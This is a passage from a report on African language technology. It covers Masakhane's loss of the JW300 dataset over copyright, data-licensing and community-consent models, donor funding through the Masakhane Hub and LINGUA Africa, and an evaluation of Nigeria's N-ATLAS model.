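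Masakhane, the network of researchers on African language technology, built JW300 into a training program that beginners could run. A volunteer chose one of 101 African languages, and the program loaded the matching English sentences and trained a translation model. *Masakhane* (2020) reports that 25 contributors had published 30 results for 28 languages by February 2020. By the following year, the network had models for more than 35 languages. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021) praised this work but warned that JW300 was heavily biased towards religious content.

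As the project grew, Masakhane asked the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi for legal advice. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) dates the advice to 2023, four years after JW300 came out. Teresa Hackett of the non-profit Electronic Information for Libraries writes that CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Witnesses' website expressly prohibiting text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. CIPIT then requested permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the Witnesses refused. Masakhane stopped using JW300 and moved towards data that communities produce themselves, according to CIPIT's *“AI for Good” Case 1*.

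At least some of the researchers thought they had permission to use JW300, since the Twi paper described it as free for all non-commercial use. But a dataset licence can grant only the rights that its issuer holds. This problem may be common. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba examine 249 projects and describe copyright status and permissions in the field as often unclear or poorly documented.

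Okorie and Marivate say that losing JW300 had a major impact on African language technology. The loss was probably worst for the smallest languages, which had no other translated text of that size. For larger languages, Adelani's experiments showed that a few thousand well-translated news sentences could make up for part of the loss. News sentences also suit everyday subjects better than religious magazines do.

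### Three ways to make access lawful

A government can create a copyright exception that lets people copy works for computer analysis without asking the owner. *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*, a legal case study, argues that the rules in the European Union or the United States might have allowed Masakhane's non-commercial research. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. The source website's terms of use were a second obstacle, because a contract can forbid what copyright law allows. A useful exception therefore needs a clause that stops contracts from overriding it.

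A copyright exception costs the state little and helps every researcher. But it may let researchers analyse a text without letting them republish it as a dataset, and JW300 was so useful because its text was republished. It also does not require radio stations to open their archives or digitise their tapes. And if everyone can train on newspapers for free, publishers lose a possible source of income.

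Malawi could consider this now. Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill* reports that the country's ICT minister said in 2026 that the government was drafting a national AI strategy and wanted to bring an AI bill to parliament before December. The stated purpose is to deal with ethical risks, and there is no sign yet that the bill will cover copyright.

Negotiating licences, as the World Bank did, can secure material that is not online, and owners can agree to commercial use. This approach suits large organisations with lawyers. When data scientists asked South Africa's public broadcaster for language data, it told them to arrange licences first because models trained on the data might make money. Few volunteer researchers can do that. Owners can also refuse, as Jehovah's Witnesses did. Governments could start with their own leaflets, speeches and reports, which they often own outright.

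The Nwulite Obodo licence, or NOODL, bases its terms on the user's country, so that a student in Lilongwe should not face the same demands as a technology company in California. CIPIT's director, Melissa Omino, told a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, that the licence combines elements of copyright with recognition of cultural knowledge and lets a community negotiate what it wants in return (IGF, *WS 323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes*, 2025).

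But location is a rough measure of wealth and power. A multinational may have an office in Nairobi, and a foreign company may buy a Malawian start-up that already has the data. At the same session, Deshni Govender, who worked on Germany's FAIR Forward programme, noted that people within African countries also exploit communities in the name of open collaboration. Enforcement is also difficult because no one can easily prove which recordings were used to train a model.

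### Full openness or community control

One argument for full openness is that most developers of African language software have little time and money. JW300 spread quickly because beginners could use it without a lawyer or a budget. Okorie and Marivate report that KenCorpus, an open collection of Kenyan language data, has been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Common Voice is more open than most datasets because its users do not have to name the source.

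Okorie and Marivate reply that openness can take decisions away from the people who supplied the data. Their example is MakerereNLP, a project that collected text and speech in Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, partly from unpaid volunteers. Its licence, CC BY-SA, allows commercial use, so a company could sell a product built from the data to the people who donated their voices. A supporter of openness could answer that those people may still be better off with the product. That depends on whether they can afford it and whether it works in their language.

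Licences meant to prevent this have drawbacks. CC BY-SA requires anyone who publishes an adapted dataset to use the same licence, which may put companies off investing in it. CC BY-NC forbids commercial use. A developer can't publish a single dataset that mixes material under the two licences, because CC BY-SA requires the result to allow commercial use. With so little text in most African languages, being unable to combine datasets is a serious disadvantage.

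Supporters of community control want more than a different licence. Omino distinguishes a person's consent to be recorded from ownership, because the whole community has an interest in what happens to its language. She wants communities to discuss a project before individuals agree to it, share in any benefits and be able to veto harmful uses. Govender suggests learning from the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources such as plants.

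In practice, it is hard to decide who can speak for a language. Chichewa has more than 20 million speakers in at least four countries, and a chief in central Malawi has no obvious authority over a speaker in Zambia. Individual payments would also be tiny, at less than five cents per speaker if a company paid $1 million for the library and the trustees divided it equally. Omino responds that benefits need not be royalties. The communities she has consulted generally prefer something lasting that everyone can use, and access to the finished AI tool could count as a benefit.

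Both sides have a strong case, but for different material. A government leaflet about vaccination contains no private information, and the public has already paid for it, so there is little reason to restrict it. A newspaper has a business to protect and might want to charge companies a fee. Recordings of phone-in callers need the tightest control, since the callers never agreed to AI training and people may recognise their voices. The Chichewa library could set separate terms for each kind of material.

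### Asking the public: Togo and the Malawi Voice Data Commons

A government can also avoid the copyright on existing material by asking people for new material. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Togo, a member of the ATLAS Umoja alliance, invited its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models in the country's languages. Barker does not mention licence terms, payment or results.

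An open call is cheap and can reach speakers of languages that have no newspaper or radio archive, but it may not attract many of them. Rwanda's volunteers mostly needed a personal approach, so Togo will probably need local organisers as well as an announcement. Contributors can also send in text they did not write. If somebody uploads a chapter of a schoolbook, Togo could have the same problem as JW300, so the government needs to ask from the beginning for proof of permission.

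The Malawi Voice Data Commons seeks speech data for a system for reporting emergencies by voice over a free phone line, without internet access. New York University and the UN Development Programme are working on the system with Malawian universities. Software will transcribe the messages, translate them into English and pass them to the authorities. The reports could concern floods, violence against women, land disputes or corruption.

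Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes arrangements for consent and control. Organisers use picture cards to explain to people who can't read how they use the data. Committees of local leaders, women, young people and teachers meet monthly to review the system, and communities can ask for their data to be deleted at any time. Malawian institutions are due to take over completely by 2027, with universities owning the equipment and the government paying the running costs.

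The institute also writes that the system cuts emergency response times from 72 hours to six. But the University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* (2026) describes the service as not yet operational and reports that the organisers were still working out its specifications at a workshop on 29 June 2026. The six hours must therefore be a target or the result of a limited trial. The first version will handle Chichewa, although the January description also included Chitumbuka and Chiyao. Project leader Marine Ragnet told the workshop that existing AI is poor at understanding Malawian languages, and students are to collect more Chichewa recordings.

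An hour of these recordings could be more useful to an emergency service than an hour of general radio, because they will contain the words people use to report a fire or an assault. Consent is harder to get right than in Togo, where people can take their time and choose what to send. Someone calling about violence at home can't be expected to think about AI training, so the service has to help callers whether or not they agree to let their recordings be used for it.

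The promise to delete recordings also has technical limits. Staff can delete a recording, but a model already trained on it will still reflect it unless developers retrain the model without it. Mozilla Common Voice, a partner in the project, usually releases recordings into the public domain. If the emergency project did the same, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

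## The Masakhane African Languages Hub: international grants for African-led research

Masakhane, the network that had to give up JW300, started in 2019 as a group of volunteers with no funding. It now also has a grant-making arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds universities, charities and start-ups with money from foundations, technology companies and the British and Canadian governments. All the funders the Hub names are foreign, so it is a good test of whether research can be African-led when the money comes from elsewhere.

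### How volunteers became grant-makers

Masakhane means "to build together" (Digital Watch, *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*, 2026). Over 400 volunteers developed the first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages (Stellenbosch University, *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*). Because they worked together, nobody needed every skill. Someone who spoke Igbo but couldn't program could translate sentences and judge a model's output, while a programmer in another country trained the model. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, who now oversees the Hub's projects, said that annotators, model builders and evaluators are all important in the network (Cheney, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, 2025).

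Native speakers can catch mistakes that a distant laboratory would miss. In Yoruba, the words for "hand" (ọwọ́) and "money" (owó) look the same without their accents and underdots, which are missing from many public datasets. Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, reports that translation systems do better when trained on carefully marked Yoruba text. Ajao belongs to Masakhane and cites earlier experiments without giving scores, so this is more an argument for careful data than proof that Masakhane's method works.

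Volunteers can translate text in their spare time, but 200 hours of recorded speech costs about $49,000 at the African Next Voices price. A loose network also can't sign a grant contract, so donors deal with the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kilifi, Kenya, which had some experience with grants. According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, Gwadabe had already managed over $1 million for research projects, including money from GIZ. The Hub's director, Chenai Chair, had led Mozilla's Common Voice programme in East African languages. The Hub hired people to run its grants and accounts.

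### The donors' collaborative and its $10 million

The main donors coordinate their work through the AI for Development (AI4D) Funders Collaborative. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) convene it, and IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* names Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation as partners. According to the collaborative, members share plans to avoid funding the same work twice, and they sometimes finance different parts of one project or pool their money.

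Some of the Hub's funders had worked together on languages before. Mozilla announced that the Gates Foundation, GIZ and the FCDO had put $3.4 million into Kiswahili recordings for Common Voice.

Members pledged $10 million for African languages at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that this was only a start, because about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years. The pledge has since grown to $18 million, according to IDRC's *Three ways Canada can contribute global development artificial intelligence*. The FCDO, IDRC, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, provide the cash, and Germany contributes in kind.

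That is still only 36% of Brey's estimate. Divided among 40 languages, the money comes to $450,000 each, enough to buy about 1,800 hours of speech per language at $244 an hour. But it also has to pay for models, research and staff. The language initiative accounts for only about 12% of the donor collaborative's AI investments, which IDRC puts at more than CAD200 million.

Two of the contributions are public. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months, and Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* announces $3 million for the Hub. If both are part of the $18 million, the remaining roughly $10 million probably comes mostly from Britain and Canada.

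British and Canadian money also funds language research outside the Hub. AI4D's *Projects* lists an African languages laboratory in South Africa and a Nigerian project that will build Hausa and Yoruba models for education.

### Datasets for 50 languages

The Hub wants to create datasets for 50 languages. In January 2026 it asked for proposals to record speech in 18 languages and to combine images, text and speech in 40, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI*. It also offered money for testing AI in everyday African conditions, including dialects and switching between languages mid-sentence. An earlier call in 2025 attracted 93 applicants from 22 countries. It led to four grants, as The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* reports.

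At a summit in India in February 2026, Chair said the Hub would work on 50 of Africa's most widely spoken languages. This is a sensible way to reach many people with limited money, but it leaves out most of the continent's 2,000 or so languages.

Sources differ on how many people the Hub is meant to benefit, and by when. The Hub's website promises AI tools for one billion Africans by 2029, while its article for Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* gives 2030. The British government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (DSIT, 2026) mentions 40 languages and up to 700 million people. Like FAIR Forward's billion, these must be counts of speakers, not users. An evaluator could check the target for the Hub's Project Echo, which is meant to benefit 20,000 women through AI for livelihoods and low-risk health care.

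### LINGUA Africa: 26 awards from over 800 applications

The Hub makes grants through LINGUA Africa, which it runs with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* offered money in three categories, with proposals due by 15 June 2026. Compute credits are prepaid time on Microsoft's or Google's machines.

| Category | What it pays for | Cash, up to | Compute credits, up to |
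|---|---|---|---|
| Data creation | Collecting, translating, checking or licensing data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Model or tool development | Models, benchmarks and technical tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sectoral applications | Trying out or running a service, for example in health or farming | $250,000 | $400,000 |

These amounts are guidance, and applicants could ask for more with a strong reason. If all 26 winners had received the highest suggested amount of cash, the total would have been $6.5 million, but some receive only credits, so the actual sum is probably well below that.

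Funding in the data category looks small compared with the cost of recording speech. At the African Next Voices price, $50,000 buys about 205 hours in one language. Makerere University in Uganda won an award for recordings about maternal and child health in five languages, and the same sum would pay for about 41 hours in each. Compute credits don't cover this cost, because a university can't use them to pay speakers or transcribers.

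The Hub received over 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, as Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports. The success rate was therefore at most:

26 ÷ 800 = 3.25%

About one applicant in 31 (3%) won a grant, similar to the 4.3% in the 2025 call. This competition suggests that more people want to do the work than there is money to fund, although not every proposal will have been good. If each application took one person a week, the unsuccessful applicants spent a total of about 15 years of work on them.

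### Which countries, sectors and languages won

The updated page of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the lead organisation, country and languages of each project. Organisations in 14 African countries lead 21 of the 26 projects. Kenya has five, including one led by the World Health Organization, a UN agency headquartered in Geneva. Malawi, Uganda and Sierra Leone have two each. Organisations in the United States lead three of the other five projects, and organisations in France and the United Arab Emirates lead one each.

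Organisations outside Africa submitted about 15% of the applications and won 19% of the awards. Their success rate was roughly 4.2%, compared with 3.1% for African organisations. Only five organisations from outside Africa won awards, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the titles and the organisations' fields of work, health received by far the most awards:

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
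|---|---|---|
| Health | 11 | Digital Umuganda's Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers |
| General language resources and other uses | 8 | A speech and text collection in Krio, the lingua franca of Sierra Leone |
| Agriculture | 3 | Voice advice in Chichewa and Tumbuka for small farmers in Malawi |
| Law | 2 | Help for women and girls in Malawi with access to justice |
| Education | 1 | Text and speech in Awngi for Ethiopian primary schools |
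| Journalism | 1 | Data from community media in seven languages |

Two of the health projects also cover agriculture or education.

Large languages appear most often. Counting different names for the same language as one, Kiswahili, Chichewa and Dholuo each feature in five projects, and Hausa, Wolof and Kinyarwanda in four. Some of this overlap may make good use of earlier investments. For example, African Next Voices has already recorded Dholuo and Kalenjin, so a Kenyan farming service could build on those recordings and spend its grant on the service itself. But if each project collects its own Dholuo speech, the funders will be paying for the same work several times.

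Four of the 26 projects that won grants focus on small languages. Injibara University in Ethiopia is working on Awngi, and the Kenyan organisation Ushahidi is working on Tonga and two very small languages of Zimbabwe, Tjwao and Doma. KmerAI, based in France, is recording three languages of the Cameroonian Grassfields. Arusha Technical College is building Tanzania's first substantial dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language. Another project, by the Nigerian group HausaNLP, covers four dialects of Hausa so that speech recognition works for more than the standard form.

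These awards matter because companies are unlikely to pay for work on Tjwao. Still, four projects out of 26 won't change the position of small languages in general. Sepedi, Xitsonga, Siswati and Tshivenda, which had very little training text in the South African study, are not on the list.

### What the partnership rule does

Foreign organisations could apply for LINGUA Africa only if they showed "meaningful partnership" with African institutions or communities "where relevant". The Hub's January call was stricter, requiring applicants to be based in Africa or have a presence there.

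The rule gives African institutions some bargaining power. Suppose an American company wants to build a medical speech dataset in Luganda. It needs a Ugandan university or clinic to support its application, and that institution can ask for a share of the budget, jobs for its researchers and joint authorship before it agrees. Without the rule, the company could hire individual speakers online without involving a Ugandan institution.

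But the call does not define "meaningful" or set a minimum share of the money for the African partner. The foreign organisation can lead the project, and an African university could end up recruiting speakers while an American company trains the models. The list of winners names only the lead organisations, so readers can't tell who the partners are or what they do. Publishing each partner's role and budget would cost the Hub very little and make the rule much easier to enforce.

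Cooperation between African countries may matter as much as partnership with countries outside Africa. Many African languages are spoken in more than one country, and several grant winners plan to work across borders. The Infectious Diseases Institute in Uganda, for instance, is working in languages of Uganda, Kenya and Ethiopia. Such cooperation comes closest to Masakhane's original method, although a project with one lead organisation and a contract gives volunteers less room to join in.

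### Who has paid for the research so far

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) examines two decades of research on African language technology. The researchers searched two databases for the names of African countries, languages and research groups. They used two language models to screen 36,494 papers, then checked the 2,281 likely matches by hand and kept 1,902.

The number of organisations supporting this research rose from 26 in 2016 to 64 in 2020 and 165 in 2024. Part of the increase reflects the growing number of papers. The researchers link the rapid growth after 2019 to networks such as Masakhane, but better multilingual models appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the networks contributed.

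The survey also counts how often papers name each supporter and each institution where the authors work:

| Supporter | Papers | Authors' institution | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (US) | 52 | University of Pretoria | 53 |
| Google | 47 | Carnegie Mellon University (US) | 44 |
| National Research Foundation (South Africa) | 42 | Saarland University (Germany) | 38 |
| Lacuna Fund | 25 | MBZUAI (United Arab Emirates) | 33 |
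| OpenAI | 21 | Stellenbosch University | 33 |
| European Union | 19 | Masakhane | 31 |
| Canada Research Chairs | 17 | University of Cape Town | 27 |
| Federal Ministry of Education and Research (Germany) | 16 | Addis Ababa University | 27 |

Five of the eight leading institutions are African, but only one of the eight leading supporters is. Foreign universities are more common further down the list of institutions, so most of the top contributors overall are outside Africa. Even so, Africans do a much larger share of this research than African organisations fund.

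South Africa is the exception. The survey lists its National Research Foundation a second time under a slightly different name, with three more papers. It also lists SADiLaR with five papers and the Department of Arts and Culture with four. If none of these papers is counted twice, South African public bodies supported 54 papers, slightly more than the US National Science Foundation. The survey lists two papers for the Federal Government of Nigeria.

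These counts are incomplete because the researchers could identify supporters for only 412 of the papers. Many of the rest have no acknowledgements, or thank only reviewers and volunteers. The survey also covers only papers with titles and abstracts in English and may miss work in African journals. It mostly describes the time before the Hub had money to give, and the Gates Foundation, now one of the largest funders, appears in just six papers.

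### Do the donors set the priorities?

Critics of foreign funding worry that researchers will study what donors want to pay for, and there are signs of this in LINGUA Africa. In the Paris Peace Forum's *African language fund for AI* (2025), the Gates Foundation proposed a fund with three themes (data, models and use cases), which closely match LINGUA Africa's three categories. The biggest grants go to applications, and the call gives priority to practical fields such as health, farming and financial inclusion. A linguist who wants to settle the spelling of a rarely written language would have to present the work as a step towards one of these.

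Donors have reasons for this focus. Brey said the language models in a South African HIV chatbot for young women and girls did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease. General recordings might never have included the word. Health and farming are also obvious priorities for many Africans, and Masakhane advised the donors on their strategy before the Hub existed. The match between the Gates proposal and the LINGUA categories therefore doesn't prove that donors overruled anyone. Showing that would require comparing the awards with what African researchers would have chosen if they had controlled the money.

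Chair is suspicious of the new interest in African languages. In an interview in *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026), she recalls that people laughed at her colleagues when they raised the subject a few years ago. She says "Follow the money" to explain the change, because technology companies now see new markets. Google.org helps fund the Hub she directs, but she still criticises the industry in public.

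### Who gains from open data

Uyi Stewart of data.org, a non-profit that works on data and social problems, warned in 2025 that many of these projects could become extractive. He said that without enough trained people in Africa, Big Tech would be the main user of the datasets. LINGUA Africa's rules make this possible because every project must contribute openly licensed resources. Microsoft and Google, which provide the credits, have the engineers and machines to turn a new Luganda dataset into a product within weeks, while a start-up in Kampala may need a year to do anything with the same data.

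In its article for Research ICT Africa, the Hub calls for "linguistic sovereignty", meaning that Africans should own and control their languages' digital resources. It says that partnerships should mainly benefit African organisations, and that communities should receive fair pay, access to the finished technology and a say in how others use it. It also says that developers should use data only for purposes people agreed to.

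A standard open licence such as CC BY makes it hard to limit data to agreed purposes. The LINGUA call asks for governance that enables reuse but does not name a licence, so the Hub could allow one with conditions, such as the Nwulite Obodo licence. The article also calls for independent African infrastructure, whereas the LINGUA credits are for American companies' cloud services.

Even if foreign companies benefit most, speakers may still get better services sooner. The loss is in jobs, profits and control. To measure this loss, the Hub would have to record who uses the datasets and for what, which is difficult when anyone can download them.

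Chair has also met communities in which younger people want to record their language but older relatives refuse because they consider it private. She thinks the work should not go ahead if a community is not interested, but admits she doesn't know who can give permission when its members disagree.

The companies could also keep more of the benefit in Africa by owning the service together. Huniki Federation is a cooperative of African start-ups that plans to offer services in many languages. But it also depends on a foreign grant of $1 million, which runs until July 2028 and was made to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025).

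### Aid cuts and the end of the grants in 2029

The best-documented effect of the aid cuts so far is the loss of the US Agency for International Development as a donor. The agency belonged to the funders' collaborative until the American government dismantled it in early 2025. Cheney reported that the loss made the remaining donors more eager to pool their money.

Their AI budgets do not seem to have shrunk since. Britain's AI for Development programme was worth £53 million in April 2025, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025). In February 2026, the technology news site DIGIT put it at £58 million and reported new support for the language hub. Britain did this despite its decision to cut total aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The language initiative grew from $10 million to $18 million. German support is less certain, since FAIR Forward, which was to give technical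 help, ended in 2026.

The greater danger is that several grants end at almost the same time. The Gates grant runs until about January 2029 and the British programme until March 2029, the year the Hub hopes to have reached a billion people. When the grants end, somebody will still need to host and correct the datasets, and health services will still need to pay for computing.

In January 2026, the Hub asked applicants for plans to continue their work after the funding ended, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. A farming service might charge banks or seed companies, but a sign-language dataset is unlikely to earn anything. The Hub is already working with the Lacuna Fund, an earlier donor initiative, to find the datasets that the fund paid for and keep them available. Shared tools may also last longer than individual projects. The network is testing MasakhaneTool, an open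 program for labelling data, according to Masakhane's *We're looking for testers*. Later projects could use the program without paying to build their own.

No African government is among the Hub's named funders. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke strongly in favour of its work at the summit in India, but the money announced there came from Britain and its partners. General science funding is similar. Research councils from 20 African countries lead the Science Granting Councils Initiative, but IDRC's *Building stronger science systems* reports that the initiative's new CAD50 million comes from IDRC, Norway, Britain and the Wellcome foundation.

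African governments could afford a meaningful share of the Hub's funding. The Gates grant is worth about $1.5 million a year, which 20 governments could match by paying $75,000 each. In return, they could ask for seats on the committees that choose the languages and projects. That would reduce foreign donors' influence, but governments have their own preferences. Chair warns that choosing some languages over others can worsen political tensions, and that better language technology can help states monitor what people say.

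## Nigeria's N-ATLAS: a government commissions its own language model

No African government is among the named funders of Masakhane's Hub, but Nigeria's government has commissioned its own models. In September 2025 the communications ministry and Awarri, a start-up in Lagos, released N-ATLAS, which consists of a language model for English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, along with four speech recognisers. The language model handles the three Nigerian languages much better than an earlier Meta model of the same size. But the strongest American models are better at answering questions about Nigeria, and the ministry's public chatbot runs on Meta's models.

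### The agreement and the recordings

Awarri started in robotics. Its co-founder Silas Adekunle became known for Mekamon, a consumer robot that Apple sold in its stores. The government announced the language project in April 2024, according to TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages*. It partnered with Awarri that September, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*.

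Awarri first built LangEasy, an online platform for collecting speech. The government found many of the speakers through 3 Million Technical Talent (3MTT), its technical training programme. Thousands of people recorded themselves in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Nigerian Pidgin, and the team then cleaned and transcribed the recordings. A state training programme is a quick way to reach speakers across a large country, but people preparing for technical jobs are probably younger and better educated than the average caller to a health line. The Kenyan and South African recordings have the same weakness.

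The release covers fewer languages than the recordings do. The official terms of use list speech recognisers only for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, not for Efik or Ibibio. Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, told TechCabal that the team had also released a Pidgin model, but the terms do not list one.

Neither the ministry nor Awarri has disclosed what the project cost. It is also unclear whether Awarri invested its own money and how the two would divide any income from licences. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether N-ATLAS was good value, or compare its cost with the $244 that African Next Voices paid per hour of speech.

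### How Awarri built the models

The language model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Awarri's download page, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, lists about 392 million tokens of training data. South Africa's MzansiLM was trained from scratch on about ten times as much text, 3.8 billion tokens, whereas N-ATLAS started from a model that could already write English and solve arithmetic problems.

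The training data consists of instructions paired with good answers, about 318,000 pairs in English and 200,000 in each Nigerian language. To build the Nigerian-language sets, Awarri translated public instruction datasets with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, then had people check and correct the results. It also generated examples from Nigerian websites such as BBC Pidgin and the newspaper Punch. Machine translation is a cheap way to get a lot of text, but it means that American systems produced much of the Yoruba used to train N-ATLAS. The quality depends on how thoroughly the checkers worked, and Awarri does not say what share of the translations they corrected.

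The volunteers' recordings were used for the four speech recognisers, which are separate models. Awarri and the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a state body, fine-tuned them from Whisper Small, an OpenAI model. The Hausa recogniser has 244 million parameters and handles up to 30 seconds of speech at a time, according to NCAIR's *Hausa ASR*. The same page gives a "training duration" of 120 hours, which could refer to the length of the recordings or the computing time.

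Afariogun wants a farmer to be able to ask in Hausa about planting maize and get an answer without having to read. The speech recogniser would transcribe the question, the language model would write a reply, and a text-to-speech program would read it aloud. N-ATLAS doesn't include a text-to-speech program, so developers must get one elsewhere.

Awarri claims more than 80% accuracy for its models but does not explain how it measured this. If the figure means a word error rate below 20%, the speech recognisers would be about as good as Intron's Sahara v2 in Yoruba and Hausa. Nobody has yet published a test of both on the same recordings. The terms of use warn of lower accuracy in noisy places, with children, with some dialects and accents, and when speakers switch between languages.

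### A licence for up to 1,000 users

When the ministry launched N-ATLAS, it called the model "open-source" (FMCIDE, *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*). Awarri's co-founder Eniola Edun said the release invited people to innovate "without barriers" (THISDAY, *FMCIDE and Awarri Launch N-ATLAS, Multilingual Open-Source AI Model at UNGA80*).

The licence allows people to download, change and share the models free of charge, but it limits use to organisations and projects with no more than 1,000 active users in any 30 days. Those with more users need a separate licence from Awarri and the ministry, and the terms don't give its price. The licence also forbids several uses, including surveillance and military work. Anyone who publishes an adapted version must use the same licence, and a renamed version must carry the words "Powered by Awarri".

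The accurate term for N-ATLAS is "open weights", because developers can download the trained parameters under conditions. Those conditions do not meet the usual definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which does not allow a licence to exclude any group of users or field of work.

The licence's user limit applies to free services as well as commercial ones, although TechCabal describes it as a limit on commercial services. A charity that answers questions from 5,000 pregnant women a month would need permission, just as a bank would. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires a separate agreement only above 700 million monthly users, so the charity would not need one to use the original model. The Nigerian limit may bring in money for maintenance, but it applies just when a local service starts to become useful.

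The release also includes only models, not the LangEasy recordings. Other developers therefore can't train a better recogniser on those recordings, whereas they can use Rwanda's recordings or those of African Next Voices.

### Testing N-ATLAS against Llama

Awarri published ratings by human evaluators, who gave the model overall scores of 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. These scores are hard to interpret because the evaluators rated no other model for comparison. Only 140 of the ratings were for Hausa, where the usefulness score is 5.00. The Yoruba average is lower than five of the six scores listed beneath it, so it can't be their simple mean.

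In *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?*, Ajayi (2025) published a reproducible comparison of N-ATLAS with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model. Ajayi tested both on the seven tasks of AfroBench-LITE, the shorter form of the AfroBench benchmark. In the main comparison, both models received questions in chat format without worked examples ("zero-shot").

The averages below cover six tasks and exclude translation, which is scored on a different scale. The last two columns, calculated from Ajayi's results for each task, show how much the gains depend on the test setup.

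| Language | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | N-ATLAS | Gain (points) | Gain without reading comprehension | Gain over Llama's best set-up for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The rise in English scores is suspicious, because Llama was already good at English and Awarri's aim was to improve the other languages. Most of the rise comes from reading comprehension, where Llama scored 30.8% and N-ATLAS 68.4%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that can solve two thirds of the English arithmetic problems should score higher than 30.8% on questions about a short English passage.

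The scoring method is a likely explanation. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the test software usually calculates the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer and takes the highest, instead of grading a written reply. A chat model that tends to begin with a phrase such as "Let's break down the question" may assign odd probabilities to a bare answer, even when it can interpret the passage correctly. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of question–answer pairs could have corrected this tendency without teaching the model anything about a language.

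Something similar happened when Ajayi added five worked examples to a task in which the model must recognise what a user wants. Llama's English score fell from 70.3% to 5.0%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing among about 40 options, while N-ATLAS's score rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Ajayi takes this as a sign that N-ATLAS learned to make better use of examples. That may be true, but Llama's low score looks like a failure of the set-up, so the size of N-ATLAS's lead is weak evidence of how much better it uses examples.

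### How much of the gain is language

Most of the improvement in the Nigerian languages remains after allowing for these doubts. Without reading comprehension, the English gain shrinks to 2.1 points, while Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa still gain between 10.5 and 14.3. The Nigerian languages gain 8 to 13 points even when the comparison uses the best of Llama's three set-ups for each task and gives N-ATLAS no examples.

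Without the chat format, however, N-ATLAS beats the basic version of Llama by only about four points in the Nigerian languages. A developer would use the format the model was trained on, so this result is a poor guide to real use, but it does show how much these averages depend on the format.

Translation gives the clearest evidence that N-ATLAS learned the languages, because the model has to write whole sentences. Ajayi measured it with chrF, which compares short runs of letters with those in a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Translating from English, N-ATLAS scored 49.6 in Hausa, 40.6 in Igbo and 27.2 in Yoruba, compared with 26.0, 17.5 and 12.3 for Llama. Llama sometimes added comments or repeated one phrase dozens of times, which lowered its scores. In the examples that Ajayi published, N-ATLAS kept roughly to the subject but made serious mistakes. It translated one Yoruba sentence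 about friendly replies to an email into English as a confirmation that the writer was "not registered".

The model gained little factual knowledge. On exam-style questions with four options, N-ATLAS scored 33.5% in Yoruba, 33.7% in Igbo and 34.3% in Hausa, compared with Llama's best scores of 33.3%, 32.6% and 30.2%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, N-ATLAS scored around 40% in all three languages, where guessing gives 33%.

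Errors in the translated test questions make the results somewhat less reliable. In one arithmetic problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. N-ATLAS answered correctly in Yoruba, but in Igbo it multiplied by seven days instead of three and got 1,260. In Hausa it answered 180, which Ajayi counts as an error. In the Hausa translation, however, James runs only 60 metres three times a week, so 180 is correct.

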